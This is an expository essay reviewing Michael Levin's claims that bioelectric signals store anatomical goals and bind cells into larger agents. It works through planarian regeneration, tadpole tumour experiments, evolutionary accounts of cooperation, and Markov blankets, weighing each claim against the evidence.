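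A difference of a few millivolts cannot specify a lens in front of a retina whose cell types are in the right order. It acts more like a trigger for a genetic programme that the cells can already carry out. The experiment is good evidence that voltage helps determine which organ forms where, but it does not show that a voltage pattern stores the anatomy of an eye.

### Can a voltage pattern store anything?

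The resting voltage of a cell depends mainly on which ions its open channels let through. Suppose that potassium alone would hold the inside at -90 millivolts and sodium alone at +60. If the membrane's conductance, meaning how easily current flows, is $g_K$ for potassium and $g_{Na}$ for sodium, the cell rests at the weighted average

$$E = \frac{g_K(-90) + g_{Na}(60)}{g_K + g_{Na}}$$

If 87 per cent of a cell's conductance is to potassium, the cell rests at about -70 millivolts; if 53 per cent is, it rests at about -20. Cells can therefore change their voltage by making different ion channels or by opening and closing the ones they have.

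Voltage in turn affects genes, for example by letting calcium in through voltage-sensitive channels. *Membrane potential drives the exit from pluripotency and cell fate commitment*, from outside Levin's laboratory, traces how voltage also influences what embryonic cells become, acting through calcium and mTOR, a protein that regulates growth. To separate the effects of voltage from those of a particular channel, *Genome-wide analysis reveals conserved transcriptional responses downstream of resting potential change*, from Levin's laboratory, compared frog embryos given either of two very different channels that both make cells less negative.

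Gap junctions then connect the cells electrically. Take two cells, each with a leak conductance $g$, that rest at -70 and -20 millivolts. Without a connection, they stay there. Now join them through a gap junction of conductance $4g$. The voltages stop changing when the current through each cell's own membrane cancels the current from its neighbour:

$$g(V_1 + 70) + 4g(V_1 - V_2) = 0$$
$$g(V_2 + 20) + 4g(V_2 - V_1) = 0$$

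Adding the equations gives $V_1 + V_2 = -90$. Subtracting the second from the first gives $9(V_1 - V_2) = -50$, so the cells are only 5.6 millivolts apart. They settle near -47.8 and -42.2 millivolts.

The first equation also gives $V_1 = (-70 + 4V_2)/5$, an average of the cell's own resting voltage and its neighbour's voltage, with the neighbour counting four times as much. In a larger tissue, each cell would likewise settle at a weighted average of its own resting voltage and its neighbours' voltages. This kind of coupling can blur a pattern, but it cannot create or store one. If a drug closes the junction, the cells drift back to -70 and -20 millivolts. Once the drug washes out and the junction reopens, they return to -47.8 and -42.2, with no trace of the drug in their voltages. The cells still differ by 5.6 millivolts, but only because they have different channels, so the channels store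 that difference.

A lasting pattern needs cells with two stable voltages. Some channels open when the inside of a cell becomes less negative and let in positive ions, which makes it less negative still. This positive feedback can hold a cell at a second resting voltage. A simple invented formula for the current through such a membrane, with voltages in millivolts, is

$$I(V) = \frac{g}{1250}(V + 70)(V + 45)(V + 20)$$

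The current is zero at -70, -45 and -20. A cell that starts below -45 moves to -70, and one that starts above -45 moves to -20. Near either of these resting points, a cell behaves like the earlier cells with leak conductance $g$.

Suppose two of these identical cells start at -70 millivolts, joined by a weak junction of conductance $0.1g$. If a drug pushes one of them to -20 and then washes out, the pair settles at about -64.4 and -25.6 millivolts and stays there. The cells now differ only because one was exposed to the drug. With a junction of conductance $4g$, the difference disappears, and both cells end up at -70 or both at -20. In this example, a difference lasts only if the junction's conductance is less than a sixth of $g$. A tissue could use strong junctions to keep a whole patch at one voltage and weak ones to preserve the border between patches.

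The second stable state could also come from feedback between voltage and genes. Pai and colleagues found that suppressing Pax6 disrupted the negative clusters in 76 per cent of embryos, and that changing the voltage altered where Pax6 was active. If voltage promotes a gene whose effects maintain that voltage, the two could hold the memory together, even in cells whose channels alone would not provide two stable states.

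### Worms that regrow two heads

The calculation implies that briefly closing gap junctions should leave no trace unless something in the tissue has more than one stable state. Levin's laboratory has done this experiment in *Dugesia japonica*, a planarian (a small flatworm that can regrow its whole body from a piece). A trunk without its head and tail normally grows a head at the front and a tail at the back. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* reports that some planarians do this almost without error, although their cells have accumulated many genetic differences.

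In 2010, Néstor Oviedo and colleagues reported that planarian trunks grew two heads after a temporary treatment that blocks gap junctions. According to *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, the worms regrew two heads when the researchers cut them again in plain water, long after the drug had left their tissues. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues studied worms that had seemed unaffected by such treatment. The researchers kept trunks in octanol, which blocks gap junctions, for the first three days after cutting, then waited until day 21 to count heads and cut again.

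| Worms cut | Treatment after cutting | Result | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary worms | Octanol | 25% grew two heads | 593 |
| Two-headed worms | Plain water | 100% grew two heads | 100 |
| Normal-looking worms from the octanol group | Plain water | 23% grew two heads | 155 |
| Normal-looking worms from the octanol group | Octanol again | 24.5% grew two heads | 439 |
| Two-headed worms | SCH-28080, which makes cells more negative | 34% grew one head | 102 |
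| Normal-looking worms from the octanol group | SCH-28080 | 1% grew two heads | 100 |

The worms in the third row, which Durant and colleagues call cryptic worms, had one head and one tail, but surprisingly, almost a quarter of them grew a second head when cut in plain water. Untreated trunks of this size never did. Octanol might have had some effect other than blocking gap junctions, but suppressing three of the genes for gap-junction proteins also produces two-headed worms.

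Durant and colleagues looked for what distinguished the cryptic worms and found a difference in voltage. In ordinary worms the head is less negative than the tail, but in cryptic worms the tail was also less negative, like the head. They found no hidden head tissue in the tails, and the dividing stem cells were distributed normally. A gene that marks the early head was active only at the front, and a gene that marks the tail was active in its normal place.

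The voltage measurements have gaps. The dye reached only about the outer 0.05 millimetres of the worm, and the comparison concentrated on cryptic worms that went on to grow two heads, so it doesn't show whether the other cryptic worms also had tails with head-like voltage. Nobody measured whether single cells had two stable voltages. The results with SCH-28080 are more persuasive because the researchers changed the voltage deliberately. The drug turned about a third of the two-headed worms back into one-headed ones, which then regrew a single head through at least four more rounds of cutting. Two-headed worms that received only the solvent stayed two-headed every time.

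Deer farmers have long known of an example of anatomical memory in antlers. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* describes how an injury to one point on an antler can lead to an extra branch in the same place on the antlers that the deer grows in later years, after it has shed the injured one. Some record of the injury's position must survive in the head for months, although the observation does not show that the record is electrical.

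### Chemical gradients and local rules

The better-known explanation of how planarians tell head from tail is chemical. Cells release signalling proteins called Wnts, which raise the level of the protein beta-catenin in nearby cells. High Wnt activity leads to a tail. *A functional genomics screen in planarians reveals regulators of whole-brain regeneration* explains that signals from the front, including the protein Notum, inhibit Wnts and so allow a head to form.

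In outline, a trunk could regrow a whole worm from these signals without any plan of one:

1. The wound that faced the old head makes Notum, which lowers Wnt activity there, and a head begins to form.
2. The wound that faced the old tail makes Wnts, and a tail begins to form.
3. The signals spread, so that Wnt activity rises gradually from the new head to the new tail.
4. Each cell, or the stem cell that replaces it, becomes whatever suits the local level of Wnt activity.
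5. When the whole range of levels is present and the cells match it, change stops.

The worm reaches its target morphology, but every step depends on conditions near a cell. The process is still goal-directed in the minimal sense. Researchers disagree about whether any part of the tissue represents the finished form and compares the body with it.

Chemical signals can determine whether a head or a tail forms. *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel* reports that when Petersen and Reddien suppressed beta-catenin in another species, large trunk fragments grew heads at both ends with no electrical treatment. Durant and colleagues maintain that voltage changes act before the genes that build a head, and that models based on Wnt signalling cannot yet explain why the two-headed form lasts, why a change in voltage can reverse it, or why the outcome varies at random.

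The last of these is the strongest point against a purely chemical account. Durant and colleagues also cite earlier work from their laboratory in which SCH-28080, a drug that makes cells more negative, prevented extra heads even in worms with suppressed beta-catenin. The level of beta-catenin therefore can't be the only thing that determines whether extra heads form, and voltage must act alongside it or after it. The review *An insight into planarian regeneration* mentions a possible connection, since praziquantel, a drug that acts on calcium channels, also causes extra heads in flatworms. But none of this requires a stored picture of the worm, because voltage and calcium can act as local signals just as Wnt proteins do.

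The two-headed form can also last without a stored picture of the body. When a trunk is cut from a two-headed worm, each of its ends used to face a head. If a wound that faced a head always grows a head, the trunk will regrow two heads every time it is cut. It only has to retain which way its tissue was facing. Levin's laboratory has considered a version of this idea in which the direction of the worm's nerve cords determines what grows at a wound. *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria* tested this by making L-shaped cuts that redirected the cords.

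Cryptic worms are harder to explain by the direction of the tissue, since they have a normal head and a normal tail. They show that a worm's present anatomy and the genes examined so far do not fix what it will regrow. But they don't seem to retain a plan for two heads either, since only about a quarter of them grow two, and when Durant and colleagues treated neighbouring pieces of one worm with octanol, the pieces could turn out differently. In their model, a cryptic worm has lost an instruction without gaining a new one. An ordinary worm sends a signal from front to back that makes a head less likely to form at the tail end. The abnormal voltage in a cryptic worm's tail blocks this signal, and the head and tail programmes then compete at random at each wound.

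The same is true of the finer details of anatomy. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that when decapitated worms of another species, *Girardia dorotocephala*, were briefly treated with octanol, they grew heads shaped like those of other planarian species. One genome thus produced a wide range of forms, but local interactions may be enough to produce them, since the same laboratory's simulation of interacting cells and physical forces reproduced the changes in shape.

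### How much of this has anyone else found?

Researchers outside Levin's laboratory found evidence that electricity influences head and tail formation before the laboratory existed. In the 1940s and 1950s, Marsh and Beams controlled which end of a planarian fragment became the head by applying electricity from outside, as *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism* recounts. At the University of Aberdeen, Rajnicek, Ihalainen and colleagues have investigated the voltage gradient inside the worm, as described in a conference abstract, *Bioelectrical control of axial regeneration in planaria flatworms* (2019). They consider it unclear which cues decide between head and tail.

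A second laboratory has also found evidence that tadpoles correct facial abnormalities, although it too is at Tufts and has ties to the same research centre. Pinet and colleagues mention an unrelated study in which the facial cartilage of ordinary tadpoles became more alike before metamorphosis, as one would expect if tadpoles routinely correct small errors. The more striking results, the eyes on the gut and the cryptic worms, still depend on work from Levin's laboratory. Other laboratories should repeat these experiments, ideally with researchers who count the worms' heads without knowing which worms received the drug.

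Planarian biologists have published one direct objection, to a report from Levin's laboratory about a worm that grew two heads after a trip to space. *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel* notes that two-headed worms also occur on Earth. One researcher found four in a single untreated culture, and the zoologist Thomas Hunt Morgan had reported that misplaced heads can form at any position along a worm. A single two-headed worm is therefore poor evidence for any particular cause. The objection applies much less to the octanol experiments, which compared hundreds of treated trunks with untreated ones and found a consistent proportion of two-headed worms.

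A better test of whether tissues store an anatomy would be to give them a new one. For example, researchers might use voltage to specify a head on a worm's left side without changing the Wnt gradient. If the worm still looked normal but then reliably grew a head there after an injury elsewhere, and did so again after later injuries, local rules about which way a wound faces would not explain it. Researchers can already switch a wound between growing a head and growing a tail, or start an eye in the wrong place, but they have not produced an anatomy of their choosing that the tissue then restores after injury.

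## How do cells come to serve a larger goal, and how does that fail?

A cell in a regrowing axolotl limb, a few hundredths of a millimetre across, keeps its own voltage and acidity steady. It has no setpoint for the length of a forearm or the number of fingers, but its growth and movement help to produce both. Cells can also stop contributing and multiply in ways that harm the body, as they do in cancer. If bodies are agents made of smaller agents, something must align the goals of the smaller agents with those of the larger ones, and it must be able to fail.

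Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, defines an individual by its goals. The parts that work together toward a goal belong to the individual, and everything else is its surroundings. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* calls such an individual a Self. A Self pursues goals, owns memories that link separate experiences, and is what reward and punishment act on. It must do all this at a larger scale than any of its components can.

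A rat that has learned to press a lever for food has all three marks. Cells in its paw touch the lever and cells in its gut absorb the food, but no cell does both, so only the rat as a whole can connect the two events.

It is less clear that a tissue qualifies. The axolotl's limb arguably has a goal, and its cells record their position, though each cell seems to keep a separate record. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* predicts that experimenters could train a tissue to grow into a chosen shape by rewarding it with nutrients and punishing it with shocks. Levin's laboratory was still testing this prediction in 2022.

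### The cognitive light cone

To compare very different agents, Levin plots the goals that each can pursue on a diagram. The horizontal axis is distance in space, and the vertical axis is time, with the past below the present and the future above it. An agent's goals fill a region that Levin calls its cognitive light cone, after the diagrams physicists use to show which events a flash of light can reach. The region shows how far away the agent's goals lie, which can differ from how far it can sense. For example, working toward a voyage to a distant star enlarges a person's light cone, but just seeing the star does not.

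Levin's examples are a tick, which has almost no memory and acts only on what is next to it, and a dog, which remembers a good deal but cannot care about events two weeks ahead or several miles away. The table below applies the same axes to a bacterium, a tissue and a human. The human entries are Levin's, and the others combine his descriptions with measurements from the *E. coli* and axolotl experiments.

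| Agent | Distance in space | Reach into the past | Reach into the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut bacterium | Its immediate surroundings | Several seconds | Very short |
| Regenerating axolotl limb | The whole limb, a few centimetres | Back to the embryo, if its cells' record of position counts | Unclear, though regrowth takes months |
| Human | The planet or beyond | About 100 years | Decades or more |

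Light cones can overlap. A swarm, an animal in it, the animal's liver and a single liver cell each have one, and their goals may conflict. A light cone can also grow or shrink during an agent's life.

Levin calls the diagram semi-quantitative, and the time axis is especially hard to apply to tissues. He gives the body's cells a time horizon of up to a century because they maintain a human body for that long. But a process can last much longer than the period its goals cover. A thermostat that runs for thirty years only corrects the present temperature. Cells that replace their dead neighbours every day could maintain a body for a century without any goal that extends beyond the next day. His claim about the spatial scale of their goals is more secure, since a limb's proportions exist only at the scale of the limb.

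### Three ways to join cells together

Levin proposes that cells form a larger Self partly because gap junctions obscure where a signal came from. A hormone binds to a receptor on a cell's surface, so the cell can respond to it as an external signal. A gap junction instead connects the insides of two cells. If an injury triggers a burst of calcium in one cell and the calcium flows into the next, nothing distinguishes it from calcium that an injury to the second cell would have released. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* describes this trace of the injury as a false memory for the second cell but a true one for the pair.

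Levin also argues that coupled cells cannot cheat one another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game theory model, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If the players merge and share every gain and loss, defecting no longer benefits either one. Coupled cells would be in this position because whatever a cell does to its neighbour also affects the cell itself.

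Ions carry no label, but the rest of the argument is weaker. Calcium from a neighbour may arrive later, more weakly and on one side of the cell, which could reveal its origin. More importantly, genes and most proteins are far too large to pass through gap junctions, so a cell with a mutation that makes it divide faster can share its calcium with its neighbours and still leave more descendants than they do. Levin cites tumour experiments that test whether cutting cells off from their neighbours makes them cancerous. That is a consequence of his idea, but the experiments do not show whether coupled cells lose track of where their signals come from.

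Levin's second mechanism is stress, by which he means a system's response to being away from its setpoint. If the beginnings of an eye form in the wrong place, its cells are far from their setpoints and give off stress signals. Neighbouring cells use the same signalling molecules for their own stress, so the signals disturb them too, and they keep changing or moving until the disturbance fades. Some of these changes let the eye through to its proper place, so the neighbours help it by reducing their own stress, even though they have no goal that concerns eyes. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* compares this to a bacterium's runs and tumbles, with stress determining when a cell moves and when it stops.

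The paper describes stress signals as "unpleasant" to the cells that receive them, but the mechanism only requires that cells act to reduce the signal, whether or not they feel anything. Its example is healthy tissue that grows to take over the work of a damaged organ. This growth fits the idea, but the extra workload could also cause it without any distress signal from the damaged part. A more direct test would be to block a suspected stress signal in tadpoles with misplaced facial organs and see whether the organs still move to their normal positions.

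Finally, Levin holds that the whole changes what its parts can easily do. For example, if a person locks the refrigerator at night and puts the key somewhere inconvenient, their later, hungrier self eats less just by doing what is easiest. Similarly, a tissue could make some actions easier for its cells than others, and the cells would serve the tissue's goal without having any record of that goal.

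Grafting experiments provide the best evidence that the surroundings redirect cells. McMillen and Levin describe how a tail grafted onto an amphibian's flank slowly turns into a limb. The cells at its tip become toes, even though they are already in the right place within the tail. The tail as a whole is in the wrong place on the body, so the influence must come from further away.

Whether cells adapt to new surroundings also depends on how many are moved together. In the neural crest, a population of migrating embryonic cells, a single cell moved to a new position along the head-to-tail axis takes on the gene activity of its new neighbours, while a group of cells moved together keeps its own. Both results show that cells respond to more than their internal state, but neither shows that the surrounding tissue represents a goal.

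### Does direction from above require a larger agent?

McShea, whose count of cell parts suggested that cells in bodies have become simpler, offers a related account called upper direction. In a 2012 paper, he proposed that a goal-directed thing is typically a small entity moving inside a larger field that guides it. For a bacterium, the field is the food gradient. The gradient surrounds the bacterium wherever it starts and whichever way it tumbles, which explains why its behaviour is both persistent and plastic. A cell in an embryo is similarly surrounded by chemical gradients that extend across the tissue.

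*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* presents its view as closely aligned with this one, but this view leaves open whether the tissue is an agent. The food gradient directs the bacterium without being an agent or having a goal. If a tissue directs its cells in the same way, the cells may be goal-directed even though the tissue is not. To show that the tissue is also an agent, biologists would need evidence that the field corrects disturbances, for example by re-forming after an experimenter distorts it.

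### How many individuals are in one embryo?

Bird embryos show that the same cells can form different numbers of individuals, depending on how they interact. A bird embryo begins as a flat disc of thousands of cells on top of the yolk. McMillen and Levin describe how scratching the disc creates islands of cells, each of which can start its own embryo before the scratches heal, producing conjoined twins or triplets. Scratching does not change the genes, so genes alone cannot determine the number of embryos. Conjoined twins also often have organs on the wrong side, which McMillen and Levin attribute to cells between the twins that do not settle into being the left side of one or the right side of the other.

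Caldarelli, Chamolly and colleagues (2024), in *Self-organized tissue mechanics underlie embryonic regulation*, found evidence in quail that the rear of the disc, where an embryo normally forms, sends a mechanical signal that prevents other embryos from starting. Biologists had long suspected a slower, chemical signal. A ring of cells around the embryo contracts most strongly at the rear. In their model, contraction reinforces itself locally, while the tension it creates stretches the rest of the ring and keeps it from contracting. The front half begins to switch on GDF1, a gene needed to start an embryo, as early as three hours after being cut off from the rear, whereas a chemical would take roughly eight hours to diffuse the two millimetres from rear to front.

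The researchers cut quail discs in two with a laser. The outer edge of the disc normally creeps outward over the yolk and keeps the tissue stretched. None of the eight front halves with this edge still attached formed the streak of cells that marks the start of a body axis. When the researchers cut the edge away from five front halves to release the tension, all five formed streaks. Two formed a single streak and three formed a pair. New centres of contraction appeared in the released halves within one to two hours, and GDF1 was active in these centres by four and a half hours. The researchers gave another four released halves a drug that stops cells from contracting, and none of them formed a streak.

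So half a disc can form no embryo, one or two, depending on how hard its surroundings pull on it. This result, from outside Levin's laboratory, strongly supports his claim that interactions between cells determine the number of individuals. However, the interaction that matters here is mechanical tension, so the result does not support a special role for voltage or gap junctions.

A further question is whether the disc was already one individual before anyone cut it. *Twinning and Individuation* argues that the early human embryo is a unified entity from fertilisation, and rejects the older picture of a loose cluster of cells that only later becomes one. Twinning does not refute this, because a planarian cut in half becomes two worms but was one worm before the cut.

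### Why natural selection favours cooperation

Levin also suggests that cells first joined together because a cell connected to others receives information from further away, and a cell surrounded by its own offspring has a more predictable environment. But a benefit to the group is not enough to keep it together, because cells that contribute less will tend to take over if they can multiply faster. Evolutionary biologists have concentrated on this problem.

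John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry's 1995 book describes the major transitions in evolution, in which things that once reproduced separately come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. One simple cell took in another, whose descendants became mitochondria, the structures that supply complex cells with energy. Much later, some complex cells stayed together after dividing and formed multicellular bodies.

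Most animals pass through a single-cell stage, the fertilised egg, in every generation. As a result, nearly all of an animal's cells carry the same genes. Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, shows why this matters. Natural selection favours a costly act of help if

$$rb > c$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ is the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring, and $r$ is their genetic relatedness. Suppose an act costs 1 and brings a benefit of 1.5. Between cells of the same clone, $r$ is 1, and selection favours the act because 1.5 is greater than 1. If the cells come in equal numbers from two unrelated clones and help each other at random, $r$ averages 0.5. The weighted benefit is then only 0.75, and selection opposes the act. A skin cell can therefore die without leaving descendants, and its genes will still spread through the body's eggs or sperm.

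The single-cell stage also limits the damage from mutations. A selfish mutant cell can exploit the cooperative cells around it. But if the mutation gets into an egg, every cell of the next body carries it, so the mutants have no cooperators to exploit and the body is likely to do badly.

The soil amoeba *Dictyostelium* shows what can happen without this stage. When food runs out, thousands of solitary amoebae gather, and about a fifth of them die building a stalk that lifts the rest up as spores. In 2011 Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues let these amoebae evolve in conditions where relatives seldom ended up together. Mutants that exploited the others spread, and they could destroy the group's ability to form a stalk and spores. When groups consisted of close relatives, such mutations were too rare, and selection within groups too weak, for the mutants to spread.

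Bodies also police their cells. Many cells with badly damaged DNA destroy themselves, and immune cells kill some of those that don't. In many animals, the cells that will become eggs or sperm separate from the rest early in development, so a mutant skin cell that multiplies cannot pass its mutation to the next generation. In 2009, David Queller and Joan Strassmann proposed defining an organism as a unit whose parts cooperate a great deal and conflict very little. The parts need not be related, so the definition can include partnerships such as the one between a cell and its mitochondria.

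Levin regards his account as compatible with the evolutionary ones, and it mostly is. Gap junctions and stress signals could explain how cells coordinate today, while shared genes and policing explain why selection has not broken down that coordination. The accounts differ more over what goes wrong in cancer.

### Cancer as a test

In Levin's account, a cancer cell is no more selfish than a healthy one, but its Self is smaller. A healthy cell belongs to a Self as large as the body. The cancer cell, having lost contact with its neighbours, is a Self on its own and treats the rest of the body as its environment. Its goals shrink to feeding, moving and dividing. They also cover a shorter time, since the cell may kill the body it depends on within a year.

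In the standard evolutionary account, which Peter Nowell set out in 1976, a tumour is a population of competing cells. A mutation lets one cell multiply a little faster than its neighbours. Some of its descendants acquire further mutations, and those that grow, spread or evade the immune system best become more common, without any cell needing to have a goal.

Levin predicts that disrupting communication between cells can cause cancer in cells with undamaged genes, and that restoring it can turn cancer cells normal even if they still carry their mutations. On the evolutionary account, by contrast, tumours should accumulate mutations that help their cells multiply, and treatments should leave behind whichever cells can resist them. Oncologists often see such resistance, and would expect resistance to a treatment that restores communication too.

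### Tumours in tadpoles

Levin's laboratory has tested its account in *Xenopus*. In most of the experiments, the researchers injected one cell of a 16-cell embryo with RNA for an oncogene, a gene that can drive cancer. They often used a mutant form of the human gene KRAS. Such oncogenes cause tumour-like growths in up to half of the tadpoles. The cells in these growths divide rapidly, and the growths attract blood vessels. As in many human tumours, the cells are also less negative inside than the healthy cells around them. *Bioelectric Dysregulation in Cancer Initiation, Promotion, and Progression* gives a resting voltage of -60 millivolts for normal human breast cells and -13 millivolts for breast cancer cells taken from patients.

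Chernet, Adams and colleagues (2016), in *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis*, put light-sensitive proteins into the cells that received the oncogene, then used light to make the voltage of those cells more negative. With one protein, 32 per cent fewer tadpoles developed growths than without the light, and with a second protein the reduction was 31 per cent. Because the two proteins move different ions in different ways, voltage is the most likely cause. When the researchers switched on the light only after growths had formed, 31 per cent more tadpoles lost them than in the group without light. Voltage can therefore affect both whether an oncogene produces a growth and whether the growth lasts.

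Cells far from the oncogene also affect whether growths form. In *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range* (Chernet and Levin, 2014), treatments that made the voltage of these cells more negative reduced the number of tadpoles with growths by roughly 29 to 39 per cent, depending on the oncogene. This fits Levin's prediction that the relevant state extends well beyond the tumour. But the researchers traced the effect to butyrate, which is made by bacteria in the tadpole and slows cell division by inhibiting an enzyme. An antibiotic that kills such bacteria increased the number of tadpoles with growths by 32 per cent. If this explanation is right, a chemical from another species limits the growths, and the body's cells need not be passing on a larger goal.

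The most direct test of the gap-junction idea turned out badly for its simplest version. If cells become cancerous because they lose contact with their neighbours, then closing gap junctions should produce more tumours and opening them should produce fewer. Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015), in *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos*, found the opposite:

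- A small dye that passes through gap junctions spread from the growths into healthy tissue in all five tadpoles examined, so the growths were still connected.
- Blocking gap junctions reduced the number of tadpoles with growths by 5.8 to 15.8 per cent. The largest reduction came from blocking them only on the side of the embryo away from the oncogene.
- Adding permanently open gap junctions throughout the body, or only away from the oncogene, increased the number by 6.4 to 11.4 per cent.

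The researchers called the effect of blocking gap junctions unexpected. They also reviewed mixed evidence from mammals. As Levin would expect, mice lacking one gap-junction protein develop 25 times as many spontaneous liver tumours, and most human tumours make less of these proteins than healthy tissue does. But some breast cancer and melanoma cells use gap junctions to spread. Levin's 2019 and 2022 papers still describe closing gap junctions as the way cells leave the larger Self. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that signals between cells can promote or suppress cancer, depending on the tissue and the signal.

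The effect of voltage also depends on context. *The Bioelectric Code* points out that when researchers made the voltage in regions of cut planarians less negative, as is typical of tumours, the worms grew extra heads there, not tumours.

Levin's strongest case for cancer without damaged genes comes from tadpole experiments that used no oncogene. As McMillen and Levin describe them, the experiments changed the voltage of a few cells that normally use the signalling chemical serotonin to restrain pigment cells. The pigment cells multiplied, changed shape and invaded the brain and blood vessels, much as melanoma does. In each tadpole, either all of the pigment cells changed or none did. The researchers then used a computer model to find a combination of two drugs and an altered protein that would make only some of them change. The combination produced the first partly changed tadpoles in almost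 a decade of such experiments.

This shows that a faulty signal can make genetically normal cells behave like cancer cells. McMillen and Levin call the all-or-none result a collective decision, although a single chemical signal that reaches every pigment cell and crosses a threshold could produce the same result. The experiment also does not show that the cells would evolve as a human melanoma does.

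The oncogene experiments do little to test the evolutionary account. The injected RNA is not part of the cells' DNA and eventually breaks down, so the cells cannot pass the oncogene on indefinitely, and selection has little chance to favour cells that carry it. If a growth disappears, that does not show whether the same treatment would restrain cells with a permanent mutation, or for how long.

Human skin provides evidence for both sides. In 2015, Iñigo Martincorena and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the cells in normal, sun-exposed eyelid skin carried mutations that can drive cancer. Clones with these mutations had expanded under selection, as Nowell's account predicts. But the skin still functioned, so the mutations alone had not stopped its cells from serving the tissue.

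A few cancers have outlived the bodies they came from. One dog tumour arose in a single animal several thousand years ago and has spread since then as living cells passed between dogs during mating. Levin mentions transmissible tumours as a rare exception to the rule that cancer cells cause their own deaths. The evolutionary account explains them easily, because cells that can reach a new host leave more descendants than cells that die with the old one. The dog tumour also confirms the problem with the light cone's time axis, since the lineage has lasted far longer than any dog, but its cells' goals are no larger than those of other tumour cells.

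## Can Markov blankets show where an agent begins and ends?

Levin draws the boundary of an individual around the parts that work toward a common goal, so a biologist has to identify the goal before finding the boundary. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, starts with the boundary instead, which he describes statistically as a Markov blanket. He argues that anything that keeps such a blanket behaves as if it had expectations about its surroundings and acted to fulfil them. If he is right, biologists could find the agents in a body by searching measurements of it for blankets, without first deciding what goals its parts have.

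### The blanket around a cell

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off an inside from an outside. For someone who knows the values in the blanket, news about the outside gives no further information about the inside. If $x$ stands for the inside, $y$ for the outside and $b$ for the blanket, the definition is

$$p(x, y \mid b) = p(x \mid b)\,p(y \mid b)$$

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets to identify which variables in a model are needed to predict another. In a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, a variable's blanket consists of its causes, its effects, and the other causes of those effects. The other causes are included because, once an effect is known, learning about one of its causes can change the probability of the others. Suppose a *Stentor* contracts either after a tap or after contact with an irritant. If we know that it contracted,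 learning that nobody tapped the dish makes an irritant more likely.

Friston divides the blanket into sensory and active states. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, offer the cell as an intuitive example of a living thing with a blanket. For *E. coli*, the four kinds of state might be:

- **External:** the concentration of food around the cell.
- **Sensory:** the food molecules on its receptors. External states affect them, and they affect the inside.
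- **Internal:** the chemistry of the cell, such as the activity of the enzyme CheA.
- **Active:** the rotation of its flagella. Internal states affect it, and it affects the cell's surroundings by moving the cell.

In this scheme, internal states must not directly affect sensory states, and external states must not directly affect active states. Real cells fit only roughly, because the bacterium's enzymes adjust its receptors with chemical tags. A modeller can keep the scheme by counting the tags as internal states, but this is a modelling choice.

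Gap junctions are a harder case because what flows through them bypasses the receptors. If the neighbour's interior counts as external, a cell's membrane is no longer a complete blanket. The outer membrane of the pair might still be a blanket for both cells together, which would fit Levin's idea that gap junctions merge cells into a larger Self. But a modeller could instead count the ions inside the junction as part of the blanket, and then each cell would have its own blanket again.

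### One system, many blankets

Picture three beads in a row. Identical springs join each bead to the next and the end beads to two walls, and heat jostles them all at random. Let $x$, $b$ and $y$ be the distances of the left, middle and right bead from their resting positions. In suitable units, the beads follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the precision matrix

$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

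A zero in this matrix means that two variables are independent for anyone who knows all the others. The zeros in the corners belong to the outer beads, which no spring joins directly. Inverting the matrix gives the covariances, which describe how the beads vary together overall:

$$\Lambda^{-1} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 4 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The outer beads each have a variance of 3/4 and their covariance is 1/4, so their correlation is 1/3. Someone who sees only that the left bead is at 3 should therefore guess that the right bead is at 1. The middle bead is a Markov blanket between the other two, so for someone who also sees its position $b$, the best guess is $b/2$, wherever the left bead is. If $b$ is 0, the best guess is 0, even with the left bead at 3.

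A row of five beads, A to E, has many blankets. Here are four of them:

| Inside | Blanket | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C, D and E |
| C | B and D | A and E |
| A and B | C | D and E |
| B and C | A and D | E |

Eleven unbroken stretches of the row can serve as an inside and still leave something outside. The definition also treats inside and outside alike, so A and E could equally be the inside and C the outside. A tissue whose cells mainly influence their neighbours would have far more blankets, and most of them would surround arbitrary patches of cells.

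### From a blanket to inference

The free energy principle is Friston's argument that a system with a blanket can be described as inferring the causes of what it senses. It starts from the observation that anything that persists spends most of its time in a limited range of states. A human body, for example, is usually near 37°C and almost never near 25°C. Friston measures how improbable a blanket state is by its surprise, $-\log p(b)$, a statistical quantity that does not require anyone to feel surprised. To persist, a system must keep its surprise low on average.

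A cell cannot calculate its surprise, because this would require complete knowledge of its surroundings. It could, however, reduce another quantity, the variational free energy $F$, which is never smaller than the surprise:

$$F = -\log p(b) + D_{KL}\big[q(y)\,\|\,p(y \mid b)\big] \;\geq\; -\log p(b)$$

Here $q(y)$ is the estimate, encoded by the internal states, of the probability of each external state, and $p(y \mid b)$ is the correct probability given the blanket. The term $D_{KL}$ measures how far $q(y)$ is from $p(y \mid b)$, and is zero only when they match.

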